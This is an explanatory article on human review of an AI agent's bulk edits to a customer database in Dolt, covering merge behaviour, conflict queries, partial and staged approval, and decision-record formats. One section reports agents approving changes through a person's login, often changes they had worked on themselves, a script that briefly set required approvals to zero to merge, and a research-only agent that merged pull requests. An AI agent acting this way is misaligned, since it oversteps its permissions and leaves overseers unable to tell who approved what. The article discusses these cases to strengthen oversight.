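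Cell-level merging often works well, though. In DoltHub's example, one branch corrects the population of Vermont and the other corrects its capital, and the merged row has both corrections. If a clerk had raised the credit limit of a customer in Kassel during the review, Dolt would keep the new limit and convert Germany to DE. SKIP would leave that customer unconverted, and ACCEPT would undo the raise. The danger is in columns that depend on each other, such as city and country. (Without a primary key, the customer who moved could even end up in the table twice, once in each city. DoltHub's *Conflicts* explains that Dolt then treats every column as part of the key, so each edit becomes a deletion and an insertion.)

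DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025) describes functions that list conflicts before a merge. In its example, one colleague in human resources has rounded every salary up and another has rounded them down, which produces 2,745,992 conflicts. The company decides to round up, and a single command settles all of them. The preview wouldn't list the customer in Tbilisi, because Dolt doesn't consider that row a conflict. A reviewer can find such rows with a query:

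```sql
SELECT b.customer_id, n.country AS agent_country,
       l.country AS live_country, l.city AS live_city
FROM customers_base b
JOIN customers_new n ON n.customer_id = b.customer_id
JOIN customers l ON l.customer_id = b.customer_id
WHERE n.* IS DISTINCT FROM b.*
  AND l.* IS DISTINCT FROM b.*;
```

The list is usually short. If staff and customers edit 150 random rows during the review, about 11 of those rows will be among the agent's 8,540 and will take about a minute to read. The joins drop rows that one side deleted, so deletions need a separate check.

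### Approving part of a change

The reviewer of the agent's first attempt could have sent back only the 355 rows in the "Georgia → GE" group, the 60 erased credit limits and the 40 deletions. The other 7,585 of the 8,040 changes could have gone live that day.

On Dolt, applying only the approved parts of an agent's work is easy if the agent has put each part in a separate commit. DoltHub's *Dolt SQL Procedures* describes DOLT_CHERRY_PICK, which applies one commit from a branch without the others. Making 180 commits for 180 change groups would be tedious, so adding an "approved" column to approved_changes and having the program apply only the rows marked yes is simpler. Either way, the parts have to be independent. If an agent merges two duplicate customers by moving the orders from one to the other and then deleting the first, approving only the deletion could lose the orders.

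A reviewer may also be tempted to approve a change on condition that the agent fixes something. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both went into the main code without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer who has conditions should request changes instead. The agent then corrects its work and resubmits it, and the reviewer reads the diff between the two versions before approving the new one.

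Another option is to apply a small batch first and wait to see whether anyone reports a problem. Suppose the company had applied a random 400 of the 8,000 modifications in the agent's first attempt. On average, this would have damaged the records of 17 Georgia customers instead of 340 and erased 3 credit limits instead of 60. If one in ten affected customers complains within a week, each customer the full run would have affected has a 0.5% chance of both being in the batch and complaining. The chance of at least one complaint is then 1 − 0.995³⁴⁰, or 82%, for the Georgia errors, but only 26% for the credit limits.

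The rows in a batch have to be chosen at random, as in a sample. If the company works through the table in 20 batches in key order, the Georgia customers could all be in the last one. Then 340 of the 400 rows in that batch would be wrong, and everyone would have good reason to trust the agent by then because the first 19 batches had none of these errors.

A random batch can also miss errors in small groups. The 12 customers in Kinshasa from the sampling example would all be missing from a batch of 400 about 54% of the time. Taking two rows from each of the 180 groups guarantees that two of them are included, but the chance that either customer complains is only 19%, so the rows in the first batch are worth reading as well as waiting for complaints. During the week of waiting, the table contains both "Germany" and DE, and any report by country will count them separately.

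### Who or what approved

All these checks depend on the approval having come from a person. Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, found that the records couldn't show whether it had. From 3 to 16 October 2026, GitHub's settings required every change to the main code to have an approval from someone other than its author. All 263 merges in that period, excluding routine updates by a bot, met the requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In at least 57 of those cases, an agent had also worked on the change itself.

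Some of the 71 approvals passed on a decision that Manji had made, while Manji had left others to an agent, and no record shows which were which. The other 192 merges relied on approvals from two engineers' accounts, but one of the engineers said that agents read the diffs and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings.

The agents could also change the approval rules. In September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Instructions didn't reliably stop agents either. In August, an agent that was supposed to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji recommends giving agents their own logins and counting only approvals from people's logins, but the company had not yet done this when the paper was written. In a database, the equivalent is a login that lets the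 agent write to its branch but not to the live table, and that doesn't let it edit approved_changes after the review.

One of the two engineers said that reviews were useful when they tested a claim against real data, and least useful when they only confirmed what the automatic checks had already shown. This engineer had found a test that failed in three out of five runs on their own computer, although the automatic checks had passed. The other said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values. Catching the Georgia error would take this kind of review, because only the address reveals it.

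The evidence comes from one company with three engineers, including Manji, where the strict rule had been in force for only two weeks. The other two engineers were answering questions from their own manager. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to report and used an AI system to help write the paper. The 27% therefore isn't an estimate for other companies, but any company whose agents use people's logins could have the same gap in its records.

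### What a decision record should hold

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording decisions about agents' work. When a person edits something an agent produced, the record contains a hash of the original, the edits, the result, the person's name, the reason, the relevant policies and the time. An optional field says whether the person refined the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one. For example, changing "us" to US refines the decision, while changing GE to US replaces it. A company that counts the two separately can tell whether its agent is making formatting errors or factual errors.

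For the corrected customers change, a record based on these fields and on Manji's findings could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Request | convert the country column to two-letter codes |
| Base version | snapshot from nine o'clock, with its hash |
| Approved diff | hash of the diff; 8,540 rows modified, none added or deleted |
| Reviewer | name, and a login that no agent can use |
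| Rows read | two from each group, plus 300 at random; no objections |
| Decision and reason | approved; all codes valid, and addresses match in the rows read |
| Limits in force | no deletions, no changes outside the country column |
| Result | 8,539 rows applied at six o'clock; customer 23917 skipped |

CHAP keeps these records in a log that programs can only add to. Each entry can include the hash of the one before, so that anyone who checks the log can detect later tampering. The format is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect against "a human who approves without reading". The "rows read" entry is self-reported unless the review page records which rows the reviewer opened, and even that doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read them. Planted errors are a better test of how carefully the reviewer reads.

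Shahid and colleagues advise against putting sensitive data in a permanent log. The company should therefore store the old and new credit limits in a separate table with restricted access, and put only a hash of them in the log. If the company later deletes that table, the log will still prove that somebody approved a particular diff, but nobody will be able to find out what the diff contained. The company should keep the table for at least as long as a customer could dispute the change.
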